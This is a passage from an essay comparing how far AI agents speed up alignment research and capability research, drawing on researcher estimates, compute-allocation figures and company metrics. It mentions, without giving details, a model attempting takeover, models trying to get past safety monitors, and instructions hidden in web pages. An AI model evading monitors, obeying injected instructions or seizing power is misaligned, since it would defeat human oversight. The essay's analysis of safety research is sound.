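A critic of the forecast argued that the length of research tasks will also favour safety. Capability researchers may have to let a model work for weeks to find out whether a new method makes it better at week-long tasks. The equivalent test in alignment would be to give a model enough power to take over and see whether it does. Nobody can run that test, so alignment researchers already rely on shorter substitutes.

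This is a good argument about speed but less reassuring about quality, because a quick substitute measure can be wrong. Capability researchers also have some quick measures. They can judge changes to pre-training by how well a model predicts text, and changes to efficiency by what it costs to run the same model.

Some safety research can also benefit from mediocre ideas. Researchers who test a monitoring system need many examples of a model trying to get past it, and even clumsy attempts are useful. Mediocre ideas for pre-training are much less useful, because each one takes compute to test.

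Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* that some safety work doesn't need AI to have good ideas. He separates pipeline automation, in which agents carry out procedures people have designed, from research automation, in which they also come up with ideas. He expects monitoring to benefit early, since researchers can improve a monitor by trying many small changes to its prompt or training data. He also thinks designing evaluations is a narrower skill than AI research as a whole, so AI might master it at least one generation of models before it masters AI research.

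That last prediction looks optimistic, because the agent in the Meta study of benchmark design needed detailed human instructions to do well. Work done under such instructions is closer to what Hobbhahn means by automating a pipeline.

Hobbhahn also recommends that researchers write up large numbers of well-defined projects now, so that future agents can carry them out. In Anthropic's two studies, ideas written in advance didn't measurably help the agents, which gives little support for this advice on problems that already have an automatic score. The studies seem to give more support to Hobbhahn's other advice, to prepare robust metrics. A written proposal may still help if it includes a new way to measure success.

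### One researcher's estimate, revised after two months

In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an interpretability researcher says that research on catastrophic AI risks is limited mainly by good ideas. The researcher still expected a large speed-up from agents that have no great ideas, because people waste so much time finding out whether their own ideas work.

The researcher's team was developing a way to split a neural network into simpler parts. The team spent most of its time training small models with different settings, studying the results and adjusting the method. It had more than 20 versions of the training objective to compare. Agents could run several rounds of this and give people a selection of results to review. The researcher estimated that 6 to 12 months of improvements to the tools, with no improvement in the models, would make the work three to five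 times as fast as it had been a year earlier.

Two months later, the researcher cut the estimate for the team's current work to between 1.5 and 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so training runs that had taken under an hour now took more than three hours, and the results were harder to interpret. The researcher stood by the original figure for the earlier work.

These estimates are one person's impressions, but the change between them is more informative than either one. Although the method, the goal and the available tools had barely changed, the expected speed-up fell by more than half when the team applied the method to models that people use. If other alignment projects go the same way, agents will speed up the early stages much more than the later ones. A capability idea also has to work on larger models before it is of much use, so the speed-up may shrink in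 both fields.

### Who gets the agents

Companies can also decide how much AI labour goes to each field. Hobbhahn suggests using each new model for safety work first, provided there is some reason to think it can do the work safely. The informal forecast suggests a head start of one month. This would give alignment researchers a regular advantage even if the models were not inherently better at safety research.

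It is probably more practical than Demski's proposal, at least for experimental work. The skills that Anthropic's agents used on alignment failures, such as writing training code and interpreting scores, are just as useful for capability research. For conceptual work, Demski's proposal may still be better, because a model unusually good at clarifying vague concepts might help alignment more than it helps capability.

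Restricting one use of compute doesn't automatically free it for safety research. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced security rules that limited work on its Astra model. In the following week, the allocation of processors to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed, but increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of that decline. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the increase went to safety research. To shift the balance toward safety, a company would have to reserve the compute for it, as OpenAI promised to do for its Superalignment team in 2023.

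### What researchers have measured

A 2026 analysis examined how often safety research results depended on access to the most capable models of their time. It covered papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, and a language model scored 477 of them.

| What the central result needed | Share of all work | Share of highly cited work |
|---|---|---|
| No model, or a model behind the frontier | 64.4% | 44.8% |
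| A weaker model was enough, but stronger ones improved the work | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| A model at the frontier | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Most of this research could therefore have gone ahead without the newest models. Work on evaluations often benefited from stronger models, but none of the 43 theoretical papers did.

The labels are rough. The analyst scored ten of the papers by hand and agreed with the model on five. The other five scores differed by one level, and none of those disagreements involved the frontier category. The analysis also can't include unpublished work inside AI companies, where dependence on the newest models is probably highest.

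Its results are relevant to whether safety research needs capability progress to have something to study. They provide little evidence about how much agents speed up the research, because the sample ends in 2025 and researchers studying a small, old model can still benefit from having a new model write their code.

The AI companies publish more recent figures about their own work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes tracking how much of the company's AI research Claude does, how well people oversee the agents, and what the compute is used for. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area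 Anthropic measured.

Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated they were. The figure is therefore self-reported and rated by the model whose contribution it measures. It also covers AI research as a whole, so we can't tell from it whether Claude leads more of the safety work or the capability work.

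OpenAI's claim to have an automated "research intern" and its later figures have the same two limitations, since both rest on the company's own measurements and neither separates safety research from capability research. In the later figures, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. OpenAI divides this by type of task, with 79% success at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code to run finished models for users, but both fields involve a mixture of such tasks.

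Anthropic's compute figures separate safety from capability. In one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research, and about 12% of the portion that AI directed. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of safety work.

These two percentages imply that agents direct a larger share of safety research than of capability research, at least when measured by compute. If agents directed 20% of all research compute, for example, they would direct 40% of safety compute but only about 19% of capability compute, and the ratio between those two shares is the same whatever the overall share. The difference might arise because safety research is easier to hand over to agents. It might also arise because people keep control of the largest capability experiments,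 which would affect the compute figures far more than the number of projects. One week of data from one company isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The only outside estimate is for capability. It comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which had access to internal data and is quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. As of October 2026, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from the public version, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

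If METR is right, alignment research at Anthropic would have to double its pace to keep the old ratio of safety progress to capability progress. Nobody can calculate whether the pace has doubled, because alignment has no equivalent of the capability index that METR used. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doesn't think safety has kept up. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes him as saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

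There is a small clue that AI is contributing more ideas, as distinct from labour, to pre-training than to safety research. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's November update, the company asked researchers where the key ideas behind two recent models came from. Safety and post-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas. Some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas together with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones.

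This fits the view that AI will contribute useful ideas to capability research first. But post-training is also partly capability work, so the groups don't divide cleanly into safety and capability. People may also misremember who thought of what.

### When a safety idea improves the product

A lot of alignment research doesn't fit any of these comparisons because it contributes to both safety and capability. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to give the answers people prefer. Leike and other alignment researchers helped develop it to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which brought a great deal of money and attention to capability research.

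Several ideas from Anthropic's agents could also make models more useful to customers, who want models that don't invent facts or obey instructions hidden in a web page. If the agents' weak-to-strong method had worked on Claude Sonnet 4, it would have made an ordinary commercial model more helpful. But the ten winning fixes for alignment failures all came with lower scores for following instructions, which most customers would dislike.

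This kind of overlap also affects how companies count their safety work. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic classed compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, so the 6% figure for safety is conservative. 凤凰网 adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so safety's share of compute understates the effort spent on it.

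An idea that helps both fields can still shift the balance towards safety. Suppose capability research is ten times as large as safety research, and an idea saves each field 10 researcher-years of work. If safety has 100 researchers, the idea is worth about 10% of a year's progress there, compared with 1% in capability. But an idea that reduces the work in every experiment by 10% speeds up both fields by a similar proportion, and saves capability research far more work in total. Better tools for automated research, including those built for safety, mostly have this second effect.
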